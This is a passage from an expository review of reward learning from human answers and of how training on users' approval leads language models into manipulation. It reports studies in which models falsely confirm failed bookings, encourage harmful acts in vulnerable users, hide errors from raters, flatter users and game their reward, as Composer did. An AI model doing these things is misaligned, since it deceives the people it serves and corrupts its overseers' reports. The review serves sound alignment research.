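where a higher β means fewer mistakes. Let β be 1. With the manual, the person chooses correctly 99.9% of the time when 7 is at stake but only 73.1% of the time when 1 is at stake, for an average of 3.86. With the summary, they expect the better setting to be worth 4 and choose it 98.2% of the time, for an average of 3.93. The agent therefore shows the summary, although it knows nothing that the person couldn't know and the person isn't misled about anything.

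In this example, hiding the information helps only when β is above about 0.77. It doesn't help with a very erratic person, who benefits from knowing when 7 is at stake. A more reliable person would get that case right anyway, and slips mainly when they know that the choice is minor. For a perfectly rational person, it makes no difference which page the agent shows.

The whole benefit in this example comes from the person not finding out that little is at stake. Emmons and colleagues instead say that the manual is more complicated and so easier to misread, but their model doesn't represent length or difficulty. The benefit is also less than 2%, so the example is a weak reason to withhold information from real people.

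### Hiding products

Emmons and colleagues also simulated a person choosing one of five products. Each product has two attributes, drawn at random between 0 and 1, and is worth their sum. The person sees the first attribute of every product and ignores the second. The agent sees the second attribute of some products and can hide products from the person. However many products it hides, its best policy is to hide those with the lowest second attribute, counting any attribute it can't see as 0.5.

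Each setting had 30,000 trials. When the agent saw two attributes and the person chose almost at random, the agent did best by hiding four products, which amounts to choosing for the person. As the person became more reliable, hiding four products wasted more of what the person knew.

For a person who always picks the best product they can see, one can calculate the exact averages from the rules of the game:

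| Products hidden | Agent sees no attributes | Agent sees two | Agent sees all five |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.33 | 1.33 | 1.33 |
| 1 | 1.30 | 1.35 | 1.38 |
| 2 | 1.25 | 1.33 | 1.42 |
| 3 | 1.17 | 1.29 | 1.42 |
| 4 | 1.00 | 1.21 | 1.33 |

An agent should hide more products the more attributes it sees, up to a point, and should hide none if it sees no attributes. If an agent that saw all five attributes could tell the person their values, and the person then picked the product with the highest sum, the average would be 1.48. Hiding products achieves only a little over half of that improvement.

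### Whether to call it manipulation

Everitt and colleagues describe a protection against feedback tampering that still lets an agent influence an answer to make it more informative, as the false label on the cluster does. The agent's learning is sound, since it doesn't favour either answer and its beliefs obey conservation of expected evidence, but it still has an incentive to deceive the person it learns from.

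Emmons and colleagues avoid the word "deception" because a human who knows the agent's policy can still form accurate probabilities about the world, even when the agent uses a false label. Suppose the person knows that some GPU labels are false. If they prefer GPUs, they should still pick the machine with the label, because it might be true, and if it is false, they are equally likely to get their preferred make from either machine. The agent therefore learns as much from this person as from someone who doesn't know about the false labels and so forms a false belief.

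In *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems*, Carroll, Chan and colleagues (2023) characterize manipulation in terms of incentives, intent, covertness and harm. The agent on the cluster has an incentive to mislabel the machine and does so as part of a plan. If it hasn't told the person, it also acts covertly. Harm is harder to find, since the person ends up 4.5 better off on average. But Carroll and colleagues note that people can't consent to influence they don't know about, and that even beneficial manipulation may override their autonomy.

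Showing someone a false reading isn't always objectionable. In *Assisted Perception*, Reddy, Levine and Dragan (2020) had 12 people land a simulated spacecraft using an indicator that showed its tilt. Players seemed to underestimate the tilt, so the assistant learned to exaggerate it by a different amount for each person. With the exaggerated reading, players kept the craft more level and said its tilt was easier to judge. They had all played without help first, so practice may explain some of the improvement, though Reddy and colleagues doubt it explains much. This assistant falsified the reading to make people's beliefs more accurate, whereas the agent on the cluster makes people's beliefs less accurate to improve its own beliefs.

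If the person doesn't know about it, the false label seems to be manipulation, even though it benefits them. The agent could avoid this by warning them in advance that some labels will be false, and the false labels would still work. The shortened software list is easier to defend, because the person would want the same list if they knew how the agent had made it.

All of this assumes an agent with the right goal and a correct model of the person. Emmons and colleagues warn that interference by a less perfect agent might harm people, and they expect real assistants to interfere for both good and bad reasons. If the person on the cluster tends to pick whichever machine is listed first, and the agent doesn't know this, it can mislabel a machine, leave the person without the make they wanted, and still draw the wrong conclusion about GPUs.

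## How the wording of a question changes people's answers

People have habits like picking whichever machine comes first on a list. Some of these habits depend on how the agent has behaved or how it phrases its question, so an answer model that ignores them will be wrong for some questions but not others. Researchers have measured several of these habits.

### The same step from a better or a worse dog

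In *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback*, MacGlashan, Ho and colleagues (2017) asked people online to train a virtual dog to reach a yellow square as fast as possible without crossing green ones. After each step, the trainer moved a slider that ran from punishments, such as scolding, to rewards, such as treats, and the researchers scored its position from −50 to 50.

The researchers had programmed every move the dogs made. In the first two rounds, a "bad" dog walked straight through the green squares, an "alright" dog avoided them by a slow detour, and a "good" dog took the best route. In the third round, all the dogs took the slow detour. Trainers gave the first step of that round an average score of 9.8 if the dog had been bad, −18.3 if it had been alright and −10.8 if it had been good.

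MacGlashan and colleagues conclude that people rate an action against what the learner usually does. They model this with the advantage function,

A(s, a) = Q(s, a) − V(s)

where Q(s, a) is the value of taking action a in state s and then behaving as usual, and V(s) is the value of behaving as usual from the start. Suppose three routes are worth 1, 2 and 3. For a dog that nearly always takes the worst route, the middle one has an advantage of 2 − 1 = 1. For a dog that nearly always takes the best, its advantage is 2 − 3 = −1. The formula explains why the bad dog earned praise, but it doesn't fit all the numbers. A dog that had always taken the detour should have scored about 0 for taking it again.

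The researchers built a learning algorithm, COACH, that treats feedback as an estimate of the advantage, which is how much better an action is than the agent's current behaviour. They used it to teach a small robot five behaviours. Trainers can stop praising the robot once it does well, because COACH doesn't take silence to mean that the behaviour has got worse. An agent that took praise as a fixed measure of how good an action is would learn the wrong values from trainers who do this. It could also gain by behaving badly for a while, if the praise for improving outweighed the earlier scolding.

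### The same request in other words

*RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) examines the kind of ratings used in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains language models on people's ratings or choices. In one dataset, 100 people rated how harmful requests to a chatbot were, from 0 to 100. The requests included three pairs that had the same meaning but different wording. A person's two ratings for a pair were within 15 points 70.8% of the time, but more than 30 points apart 16.7% of the time. One person gave 100 to a request for steps to override a nuclear reactor's boron controls and 0 to a rephrased version.

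People are also inconsistent about identical text, so wording doesn't explain all of this. In a second dataset, one person rated the same exchange of greetings 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions. About 20% of the repeated or nearly repeated items in that dataset got ratings at least 15 points apart, compared with 29% of the reworded pairs in the first. The comparison is rough because the two datasets contain different kinds of ratings, but it suggests that much of the inconsistency would occur even if the wording stayed the same.

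Unlike random error, the inconsistency does not average out over many people. The less consistent half of the raters judged requests about 13 points less harmful than the more consistent half did, and leaving out the inconsistent raters reversed the majority verdict on 18.6% of requests. Ghafouri and colleagues think that some raters had no opinion and others formed one while answering, which in either case would leave the agent no earlier preference to discover.

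People can also lose track of an answer they have already given. Wu (2026), in *Aligning to Illusions*, had 50 people choose the better of two chatbot responses and then explain their choice. In 200 cases, the explanation page secretly showed the rejected response as the one they had chosen. People noticed the swap only 9% of the time, and many justified a choice they hadn't made. An agent that misreported a person's earlier answer might therefore get them to confirm the false version. However, the texts were unfamiliar and participants had little reason to care about them. In earlier studies of moral and political attitudes, people noticed between a third and a half of the swaps.

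Wu also ran the experiment on 15 language models, which developers increasingly use in place of human raters. Nine almost never accepted a false report of their choice. But when the experimenter reported the choice correctly and pressed the model to change it, the median model changed it 91% of the time.

### Teaching people to fit the answer model

Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025), in *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, tried to change how people answer so that their answers would fit the answer model. Designers would normally change the model when people don't answer as it predicts.

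Their participants learned a game in which a delivery vehicle drives around a grid. Each move loses 1 or 2 points depending on the road, a coin adds 1, reaching the destination earns 50, and hitting a sheep loses 50. The participants then compared pairs of short paths, mostly three moves long, and the researchers used a learning algorithm to infer the scoring from their choices. The researchers had taught everyone the scoring, so they knew the correct answer, which they could not have known if people had answered from their own preferences.

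The algorithm needs an answer model. The three that the researchers considered all apply the Boltzmann model to a number x for each path. They differ only in what x measures:

- Partial return adds up the rewards along the path: x = Σ r(sₜ, aₜ).
- Regret measures how far each move falls short of the best one available: x = −Σ [V\*(sₜ) − Q\*(sₜ, aₜ)], where the stars mean that the vehicle drives optimally afterwards.
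- Change in expected return adds the path's rewards to the improvement in the vehicle's prospects: x = Σ r(sₜ, aₜ) + V\*(end) − V\*(start).

Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues use a lottery to show how partial return differs from regret. Winning has a higher partial return than losing, but under regret, buying the ticket is a mistake even if it wins. When nothing depends on chance, regret and change in expected return give the same ranking of paths.

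The researchers tried to make people's answers fit a particular model by showing them each path's x, training them to calculate it, or changing only the question. The table compares each group with a control group. The last column shows whether the algorithm, using the intended answer model, more often learned a reward function that led to near-optimal driving.

| What the researchers did | People (control) | Intended model | Did answers move towards it? | Better reward function? |
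|---|---|---|---|---|
| Showed x | 39 (42) | partial return | yes, p < 0.01 | yes |
| Showed x | 43 (42) | regret | yes, p < 0.01 | yes |
| Trained people | 10 (10) | partial return | yes, p < 0.01 | no, worse |
| Trained people | 10 (10) | regret | yes, p < 0.01 | yes |
| Trained people, then switched games | 10 (10) | partial return | yes, p < 0.01 | yes |
| Trained people, then switched games | 10 (10) | regret | no | yes |
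| Changed the question | 9 (9) | partial return | slightly, p < 0.05 | yes |
| Changed the question | 9 (9) | regret | slightly, not significant | yes |
| Changed the question, game with chance | 10 (10) | change in expected return | slightly, not significant | yes |
| Changed the question, game with chance | 10 (10) | regret | unclear, not significant | mixed |

Showing x had a clear effect, but a designer must already know the reward function to calculate x. Training people doesn't have this problem if they can apply what they learned to a new task. To test this, the researchers trained people on the delivery game and then asked them about a game with a spaceship and different scoring. People who had learned to add up rewards still did so. Those who had learned to calculate regret were no closer to the regret model than the control group, perhaps because the training had tired them. The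 control group was already fairly close to that model, which left less room for improvement.

In the question-wording experiment, the control group saw "Which path do you prefer?" The group steered towards partial return saw "Which path has better immediate outcomes?", and the group steered towards regret saw "Which path reflects better decision-making?" Only the question about immediate outcomes had a statistically significant effect, and the effect was small. In the game with chance, where tunnels carried the vehicle to random places, the researchers asked "Which path do you prefer to start with?" to encourage people to think about change in expected return, but this wording moved them significantly towards regret instead.

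These results are weak evidence about the size of the wording effect. The significance tests compare individual answers, about 50 from each person, so one or two unusual people in a group of nine could produce a small difference. The researchers also excluded 33 of the 60 people in the first wording experiment for failing checks of understanding or attention. People who understood the game less well might have relied more on the wording.

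In the training experiment, people trained on partial return followed that model more closely than the control group did, yet the algorithm learned worse reward functions from them. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues attribute this to partial return itself, which can leave parts of the reward function undetermined. So a correct model of how people answer isn't enough if their answers don't contain the information needed to determine the reward function.

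### Choosing the most informative question

An agent that can ask only a few questions should choose them carefully. The usual method in active learning, where the learner picks its own questions, is to ask whichever question will most reduce the agent's uncertainty on average. Ellis, Ghosal and colleagues (2024), in *A Generalized Acquisition Function for Preference-based Reward Learning*, describe it before proposing an improvement. The agent picks the question Q that maximises

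I(θ; answer | Q) = H(θ) − E[H(θ | answer, Q)]

Here H is entropy, a measure of uncertainty in bits. It is 1 bit when two possibilities are equally likely and 0 when one is certain. The second term is the average uncertainty that will remain after the answer, which the agent calculates from its answer model.

Suppose an agent could reorganise a person's files and thinks there is an even chance that the person wants this. It can ask a neutral question, "Would you like me to reorganise your files?", or a leading one, "Your files are in a terrible state. Shall I sort them out for you?" Of the people who want their files reorganised, 80% say yes to the neutral question, as do 20% of those who don't. For the leading question, the figures are 95% and 85% respectively. These figures are invented, and the effect of the wording is much larger here than any Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues measured.

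After a yes to the leading question, the correct belief is

0.5 × 0.95 / (0.5 × 0.95 + 0.5 × 0.85) = 0.53

| | Neutral question | Leading question |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of a yes | 0.50 | 0.90 |
| Correct belief after a yes | 0.80 | 0.53 |
| Correct belief after a no | 0.20 | 0.25 |
| Average information in an answer | 0.28 bits | 0.02 bits |

An agent that knows these figures will ask the neutral question, which is about 13 times as informative as the leading one. If it asked the leading question, it would learn almost nothing from a yes, but nearly as much from a no as from the neutral question.

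Suppose the agent ignores the wording and applies the 80% and 20% figures to both questions. A yes to the leading question then moves its belief to 0.80 and a no moves it to 0.20. Nine people in ten say yes, so its average belief afterwards is 0.9 × 0.80 + 0.1 × 0.20 = 0.74, although only half of all those asked want their files reorganised. The agent predicts a yes only half the time, so it expects its average belief to stay at 0.50 and still obeys conservation of expected evidence.

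Whether such an agent will choose the leading question depends on how it selects its actions. Suppose reorganising the files is worth 1 to someone who wants it and −1 to someone who doesn't, and the agent does it only if the person says yes.

| | Neutral question | Leading question |
|---|---|---|
| Expected by a planner with the right answer model | 0.30 | 0.05 |
| Expected by a planner that ignores wording | 0.30 | 0.30 |
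| Average score recorded in trial-and-error training | 0.30 | 0.54 |
| Real average value to the person | 0.30 | 0.05 |

The planner that ignores wording rates the leading question no higher than a neutral one, as Christiano and Taylor would predict. It also rates it no lower, so it might ask the leading question if that question were slightly shorter.

A policy trained by trial and error asks real people instead of predicting their answers, and it receives whatever score a fixed reward model assigns. After each yes, the reward model assigns a probability of 0.8 that the person wants the work done, and gives a score of 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6. The leading question gets a yes 90% of the time, so its average score is 0.54. Training therefore makes the policy ask it more often, even if nobody has given the policy any understanding of persuasion.

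The result is the same as for Taylor's agent with two models of one person. Christiano asked why anyone would build such an agent. One answer is that designers who train a policy against a fixed reward model don't have to build the model that predicts people, because real people are present.

An agent that chooses its questions well can ask far fewer of them. In the simulations in *Simultaneous Forward and Inverse Human-in-the-Loop Optimization* (2026), a robot needed 958 random questions to reduce its error about a person's preferences to 10%. It needed 563 when it chose questions by information, and 413 with a method that also looked for questions near the boundary between what the person would accept and reject. Ellis and colleagues point out that the standard information-based method can still waste questions on details of θ that don't affect what the agent does. They favour questions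 after which the remaining candidate reward functions lead to the same behaviour, and report improvements of up to 85% when the agent has to use what it learned in a new setting.

Choosing questions can also make a bias worse. *Optimal Design for Active Preference Learning with Biased LLM Judges* (2026) considers a language model that stands in for human raters and whose errors balance out over a typical set of comparisons. Suppose it overrates the first option in half of them and underrates it in the other half. The errors cancel when questions are chosen at random, but an algorithm that selects informative questions may take most of them from one half, which would move the learned reward function away from what people want. *Active Query Synthesis for Preference Learning* (2026) accounts for the reliability of each answer, so the agent favors questions people can answer confidently. That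 should help with careless answers, but people may also confidently say yes to a leading question.

### Helping people to notice and pushing them to agree

Xing (2026), in *Attention Limited Reward Learning*, gives a way to distinguish a helpful wording from a leading one. A person compares two options whose real difference in value is Δ. The log-odds of choosing the first, meaning the logarithm of the chance of choosing it divided by the chance of not choosing it, are

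η + βΔ

where β is how much attention the person gives to the real difference, and η is a push towards one option that has nothing to do with its value. A helpful wording raises β, so that people with different preferences answer more differently. A leading wording changes η, so that everyone's answers move the same way.

In the files example, the log-odds of a yes to the neutral question are 1.39 for people who want the work done and −1.39 for those who don't. The leading question changes these to 2.94 and 1.73, which raises η from 0 to 2.34 and reduces β by more than half. A helpful wording that doubled the neutral question's β and left η at 0 would get a yes from 94% of those who want the work done and 6% of those who don't.

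Ordinary answers aren't enough to estimate η, β and Δ separately, because different combinations of the three produce the same choices. If people split evenly between two options, the options may be equally good, or one may have a serious flaw that is hard to notice. Xing considers the second case more dangerous for AI safety. That case also requires many more answers, since halving β quadruples the number needed to find out which option is better.

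Uneven attention can reverse a ranking even when the majority chooses the better option in each comparison. In Xing's example, A is worth 2, B is worth 1 and C is worth 0. People prefer A to B 60% of the time and A to C 60% of the time, but they prefer B to C 88% of the time because C's faults are easier to see beside B. The standard method fits one score per option to all the answers and ranks B above A because B wins more comparisons in total. Xing found a small inconsistency of this general kind in 15,001 votes comparing 32 language models. It was larger than chance would explain, but it could also arise from pooling different people and prompts.

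Merker, Walker and Bobu (2026), in *Asking Smarter Questions*, tried to direct people's attention. Their robot learns to carry a mug of coffee from demonstrations, which often neglect something that matters, such as the distance to a laptop. The robot then asks people to compare pairs of movements, and it can say that it is uncertain about the laptop and ask them to focus on that. In the robot's model of their answers, people normally consider every feature of the movement, but after such a request they consider only the feature it named.

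Twelve people tried the system with and without these explanations, and with two priors. The first prior kept what the demonstrations had suggested, and the second discarded it for the neglected feature. After ten questions, the robot had recovered the reward function significantly better with the explanations (F(1, 11) = 71.92, p < 0.001) and with the second prior (F(1, 11) = 126.68, p < 0.001), and the two together helped more than the sum of their separate effects. People also found the questions easier to answer. They didn't significantly prefer having explanations, and some disliked having to consider one feature at a time. One was unsure "how much to prioritize" that feature over the others.

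The robot's request could influence people's answers even though it doesn't suggest one. Suppose the first movement keeps the mug further from the laptop and the second keeps it further from a person. Asking people to focus on the laptop will lead them to choose the first. This is harmless if the robot learns only about the laptop from their answer, as Merker and colleagues' robot does. But if a robot inferred from the same answer that people preferred the first movement overall, its question would have been leading. Whether a wording is leading therefore depends partly on how the agent interprets the reply.

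In simulations where the demonstrations had neglected one feature, the explanations helped at first. But even when the robot interpreted the answers correctly, its performance later declined because the answers didn't show how to weigh that feature against the others. In the experiment with people, the robot also knew exactly which feature was missing, so the experiment didn't test what happens when a robot directs attention to the wrong feature.

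### Varying the question to find a bias

If ordinary answers can't reveal a bias, the agent might find it by changing something and watching how people respond. *From Observation to Intervention* (Biechy, Li and colleagues, 2026) studies this with a simulated user who repeatedly chooses among several options, each with an unknown probability of success. An observer sees the choices but not the results.

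Suppose a user overlooks one success in five. An option that succeeds 50% of the time then seems to succeed 40% of the time, so the user behaves exactly like an unbiased person whose option really has a 40% success rate. Biechy and colleagues prove that an observer cannot tell the two apart, however long they watch.

Confirmation bias is different because it depends on what the user already believes. A user who is confident in an option tends to see its failures as successes. The observer can test for this by making the option fail repeatedly, since an unbiased user gives up on it while a biased user keeps choosing it. In simulations, the two kinds of user became easy to tell apart after 16 rounds when the observer could also force the user's choice, and after 27 rounds when it could only interfere with choices the user made freely.

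The same test doesn't work on the user who overlooks successes, because this user sees failures accurately and reacts to forced failures just as the unbiased user does. A run of guaranteed successes might work better, since only the biased user would miss some of them. An experimenter therefore needs some idea of the bias before choosing a test.

Biechy and colleagues don't recommend their test for real use. Sixteen failures in a row would drive most people away, and the researchers say that systems should never fabricate outcomes. Varying a question's wording is a much milder test. If an agent asked the neutral question about files to half of a large group, chosen at random, and the leading question to the rest, 50% of the first half and 90% of the second would say yes. The two halves want the same things on average, so the difference must come from the wording. An agent that ignored wording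 could discover its mistake this way.

However, the comparison doesn't show which answers to believe. The leading question may push people into saying yes, or the neutral one may leave them too embarrassed to accept help they want. Both explanations fit the 50% and the 90%. To choose between them, the agent needs some cases where it knows from another source what people want, as Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues had after teaching everyone the scoring. It could try both questions on people who have already asked someone else to sort out their files. In Armstrong's heroin example, asking some people before the drug and others after it would show only that the drug changes the answer, which the agent already knows.

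## Language models trained on users' approval

Chatbot training is a larger version of the process in which the policy drifted towards a leading question because real people kept saying yes to it. A chatbot seldom asks people what they value, but it writes replies that they approve or disapprove of, and training turns their approval into a score for the chatbot to maximise.

### How ratings become a reward

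OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes the usual training sequence. Developers take a model that has learned to continue text, train it to imitate good responses, and then apply reinforcement learning. In this last step, the model answers prompts, one or more reward signals score the answers, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely.

A common reward signal is the score from a reward model trained on people's choices. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes the standard method, which Meta uses to train the AI characters that people chat with on Instagram and WhatsApp. A rater sees two replies to the same conversation and picks one. The reward model gives each reply a score r, and training adjusts the scores until the Boltzmann model, with r as the value of a reply and β = 1, fits the raters' choices as well as possible. This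 allows for careless raters but assumes that people choose a reply only for its quality. If 70% of raters pick a flattering reply over a plain one, the flattering reply scores log(0.7/0.3) = 0.85 higher, whether it was more useful or only more pleasant to read.

The chatbot then trains to maximize these scores, usually with a penalty for moving too far from the original model. If the penalty has weight λ, the best policy multiplies the original probability of each reply by a factor proportional to e^(r/λ), where r is the reply's score. Suppose λ is 0.25, the original model wrote the flattering and the plain reply equally often, and the flattering reply scores 0.85 higher. The odds of flattery become e^(0.85/0.25), or about 30 to 1, so the chatbot flatters 97% of the time, although only 70% of raters preferred the flattering reply.

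When a language model is trained on users' approval, its reward is the user's rating or a prediction of it, whereas in CIRL the rating would only be evidence about θ. In Shah's terms, the language model is a controller trained against a fixed estimator.

### Four kinds of conversation

Paid raters are expensive, while a chatbot's users press the thumbs-up button for free. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, studied what a model learns from such users when some of them reward bad behaviour. They started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small open model from Meta that had already had safety training, and trained it on four kinds of conversation:

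- In therapy talk, the user describes a temptation, such as drugs, theft or violence, and gives high ratings to replies that support it.
- In booking assistance, the user wants a flight or a restaurant table. The booking tool always returns an error, which the model sees and the user doesn't.
- In action advice, the user is unsure whether to try something harmful, such as gambling. Users who go ahead have a good time, and this can raise their later ratings.
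- In political questions, the user asks a slanted question and likes agreement.

The users were language models too. A second copy of Llama (GPT-4o-mini in action advice) read each reply from the user's point of view and rated it from 1 to 10. In every round, the researchers labeled the highest-rated sixteenth of conversations thumbs-up and the lowest-rated sixteenth thumbs-down, and trained the model to write more like the first group and less like the second. They then collected new conversations with the updated model for the next round. They trained the model directly on these labels, without a separate reward model.

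Harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds of training and grew more extreme. In one therapy conversation, a pharmacist with a gambling habit was thinking of taking medicine from work to sell. The trained model called the plan clever and explained how to keep anyone from noticing. When a booking failed, the model told users that it had gone through, questioned whether they really wanted to travel, or kept asking for details as if nothing had gone wrong. When users asked for advice about an action, the model left out the drawbacks, and many more users went ahead.

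The method found these strategies only by sampling replies at random from a model that at first behaved well in nearly every case. Small differences between mostly harmless replies were enough to start the model drifting toward the strategies. The same thing happened with Google's Gemma 2 models, including one more than three times the size of the Llama model.

### Two users in a hundred

In the experiments described so far, every simulated user rewarded the bad behaviour, which is implausible for therapy. Williams and colleagues therefore split the therapy users into vulnerable and independent groups, using profiles that gave the vulnerable users traits such as gullibility or too much dependence on the chatbot. Only the vulnerable users rewarded the model for encouraging harmful behaviour. Even when just 2% of users were vulnerable, the model learned to encourage harmful behaviour in them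 and to give everyone else appropriate advice.

Hypothetical numbers show how targeting vulnerable users can increase approval. Suppose 2% of users are vulnerable and rate an encouraging reply +1 and a careful one −1, while other users do the reverse. A model that is always careful averages 0.98 − 0.02 = 0.96, one that always encourages averages −0.96, and one that tells the two groups apart averages 1. Targeting raises average approval by only 0.04 over always being careful, and a developer who watched the average would think the product had improved slightly.

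The clue that separates the groups can be unrelated to gullibility. In a variant where half the users were vulnerable, the profiles differed only in favourite colour, which was red for vulnerable users and blue for the rest. The model learned to use colour faster than it had learned to use descriptions of character, perhaps because the word "gullible" had made a safety-trained model more cautious. In another variant, both groups opened with identical messages, so the model could identify a user only from how the conversation went. It behaved harmfully in 75% of conversations with vulnerable users and 20% of those with others.

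Williams and colleagues concede that real booking tools don't always fail and that harmful choices don't reliably put people in a good mood. They say they wanted to show that manipulative behaviour can emerge, not how often it does. They didn't test this on human users because repeatedly deploying a manipulative chatbot would have been costly and ethically doubtful. For evidence from humans, they point to a study from the same period by Jiaxin Wen and colleagues, in which RLHF led models to mislead human raters about factual and coding questions. Paid raters should be harder to exploit individually, because a model usually has no information about the particular rater who will judge it.

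### Safety data and a judge

Williams and colleagues tried two remedies. The first, mixing ordinary safety training into every round, reduced the harmful behaviour only a little, even when safety data made up as much as 75% of the total.

The second safeguard was to have GPT-4o-mini read the conversations before each round of training and remove those it judged harmful. The researchers tried giving it a general instruction, a written set of principles and a five-point scale, and also tried using the rejected conversations as examples of what to avoid. Filtering often helped, but no version worked best in every setting. In booking assistance, the model stopped claiming success and instead learned to talk users out of booking, which is harder to spot. This happened even though the judge could see the failed tool call and its instructions gave hiding an error from the user as an example of deception.

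In therapy talk and political questions, the judge removed most of the plainly harmful conversations, but the borderline ones that passed were enough to teach the behaviour. In the other two settings, it didn't classify subtle steering as harmful.

Standard tests would not have revealed the problem to the developer either. Scores for toxicity and sycophancy (flattering users and agreeing with them when they are wrong) often barely changed after training. When 2% of therapy users were vulnerable, the scores matched those of the original model. Adding safety data improved the scores, but the model still encouraged vulnerable users.

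When the researchers also had one trained model write out its reasoning before replying, it almost always justified the harmful advice by appealing to the user's wellbeing, sometimes after misreading what the user had said. Written reasoning may not reflect how a model arrives at its answer, and the researchers read examples without counting them. Still, this is close to the worry about CIRL in its original form, which is that a system whose training has fixed its goal on approval would describe itself as serving the person.

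Williams and colleagues call the behaviour "feedback gaming". They reserve "tampering" for deeper and more lasting changes to a person, such as changes in their values.

### Raters who see only part of the work

The false booking confirmations earned good ratings because users couldn't see the error. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) analyses RLHF in general when raters see only part of what happened. The rater looks at a log, forms a belief about the events behind it, and judges by the expected value of those events. G is the true value of a course of events, and G_obs is the value it appears to have. Standard RLHF assumes that the rater sees everything, so it learns G_obs and treats it as G. The trained policy then maximises J_obs, the average apparent value, instead of J, the average true value.

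In one example, an agent is asked to install graphics software. It can skip the job, install normally, or install with a command that suppresses error messages. The log shows a successful installation whether or not errors are suppressed. If the log doesn't mention the software, the rater can't distinguish a skipped job from a hidden failure.

For illustration, suppose a success is worth 7 and happens half the time, a visible failure is worth −5, a hidden failure is worth −6, and skipping is worth 0. A rater who thinks an empty log is equally likely to mean a hidden failure or skipping values it at 0.5 × (−6) + 0.5 × 0 = −3.

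| Plan | True average value | Average value to the rater |
|---|---|---|
| Skip the job | 0 | −3 |
| Install with errors visible | 1 | 1 |
| Install with errors hidden | 0.5 | 2 |

Training selects the last plan. It would select the honest plan if the rater were suspicious enough to think that an empty log meant a hidden failure more than five times in six.

Lang and colleagues define two kinds of failure. Let E⁺ be the average amount by which the rater overestimates a policy's results, counting underestimates as zero, and let E⁻ be the corresponding average for underestimates. A policy shows *deceptive inflation*, compared with some reference policy, if both E⁺ and J_obs are higher. Hiding the errors raises E⁺ from 0 to 1.5 and J_obs from 1 to 2. A policy shows *overjustification* if both E⁻ and J are lower than the reference policy's, so it gives up real value to prove that it did well.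 For example, an agent might print a long log that the rater would rather not read, only to show that an installation worked. Lang and colleagues compare this to a doctoral student who spends a whole weekly meeting describing last week's work, leaving no time to discuss what to do next.

They prove that at least one of the two must appear whenever RLHF selects a policy that isn't truly optimal and rejects the ones that are, provided that the events fully determine what the rater sees. The core of the proof is short. Every gap between apparent and true value is either an overestimate or an underestimate, so for any policy

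J_obs = J + E⁺ − E⁻

The trained policy has a higher J_obs than the best policy but a lower J, so its E⁺ − E⁻ must also be higher. Its E⁺ must therefore be higher, its E⁻ lower, or both.

The gap between J_obs and J would disappear if raters knew the agent's exact policy and reasoned perfectly, because they could then work out its average results without looking at the log. Emmons and colleagues relied on similar knowledge when they declined to count the false label on the cluster as deception. Lang and colleagues call the assumption about raters unrealistic, and it is especially unrealistic for a chatbot whose developer keeps retraining it.

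### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then a main model behind ChatGPT. OpenAI reported that the new version was flattering users and also "validating doubts, fueling anger, urging impulsive actions". It changed the model's standing instructions on the night of Sunday, 27 April, and began restoring the previous version the next day.

The update had added a reward signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down data from ChatGPT's users. OpenAI says that such data can favour agreeable answers and probably amplified the problem, but it doesn't consider the data the only cause. The update also changed how the model used memory and more recent data. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI's early assessment was that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

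Before the release, OpenAI's automated evaluations looked good, but none of those it used to approve releases measured sycophancy. In a small trial, users seemed to like the new version, while some expert testers said that it felt slightly off. OpenAI sided with the users and released it, a decision it later called wrong. Users' approval had helped to train the model and then helped OpenAI decide to release it, so a reply that won approval for a bad reason could be rewarded in training and then count in the model's favor in the trial.

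OpenAI's first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, said that the update had focused too much on short-term feedback and promised to weight long-term satisfaction heavily. That should help against flattery that people enjoy at first and later regret. But a system that learns from ratings over a longer period also has more opportunity to influence the person giving them. Williams and colleagues cite work suggesting that manipulation would be worst under such training, though their own attempts, with conversations of up to ten turns, were too unstable to test this. Decoupled approval would probably not help much, since flattery raises the rating of the reply that contains it, not the ratings of all replies equally.

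### Training on live reactions

*Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025), published by Meta, reports a controlled test of this kind of training with real users. The researchers trained a reward model to predict when users of the Meta AI chatbot would give a message a heart, which they do about once in a thousand messages. They then trained three versions of the chatbot that differed only in the weight given to this reward alongside those for helpfulness and safety. Hearts rose by 9.7% with a weight of 0.1 and by 28% with a weight of 0.3, compared with the version trained with a weight of zero. Helpfulness and safety scores fell at both weights, and helpfulness fell further at 0.3.

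After too much of this training, a chatbot kept ending its messages with lines like "Bye! Sending Love!" People often use a heart to close a conversation warmly, so goodbyes get hearts. The reward model also tended to give justified refusals lower scores, because users rarely reward them.

Across ten earlier versions of the chatbot, none of them trained to get hearts, the reward model's average scores had a correlation of 0.95 with changes in the rate of hearts. The scores became less reliable evidence once a chatbot was trained to raise them.

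Nie and colleagues saw a related failure in the twelfth version of their chat model, which they were training to keep people engaged. The new version had a win rate of 70.7% under a reward model trained on user conversations, well above the usual 50 to 65%, but only 43.7% under one trained on internal conversations. Among real users, engagement depth fell by 2.9%. The team now treats a win rate above 65% as a warning. This safeguard catches a chatbot that has learned to exploit the reward model, but because engagement is the final test, it would miss one that has learned to exploit the users.

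The case closest to CIRL comes from programming. In *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, Jackson, Trapani and colleagues describe how Cursor retrains its coding agent, Composer, on users' reactions as often as every five hours. Part of the reward came from the agent's edits to people's code. Composer learned to ask clarifying questions when an edit looked risky, because it wasn't penalized for code it hadn't written. Edits would have become much less frequent if Cursor hadn't noticed the change through monitoring and altered the reward. Earlier, Cursor had been discarding conversations in which the agent issued an invalid command, and the agent had learned to issue one whenever it was likely to fail.

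A CIRL agent should ask a clarifying question when it is unsure what the person wants. Composer's questions would have looked like this to an observer, but training had favoured them because they prevented a bad score. The agent in the cake-or-death puzzle similarly avoided an inconvenient answer, but did so by not asking.

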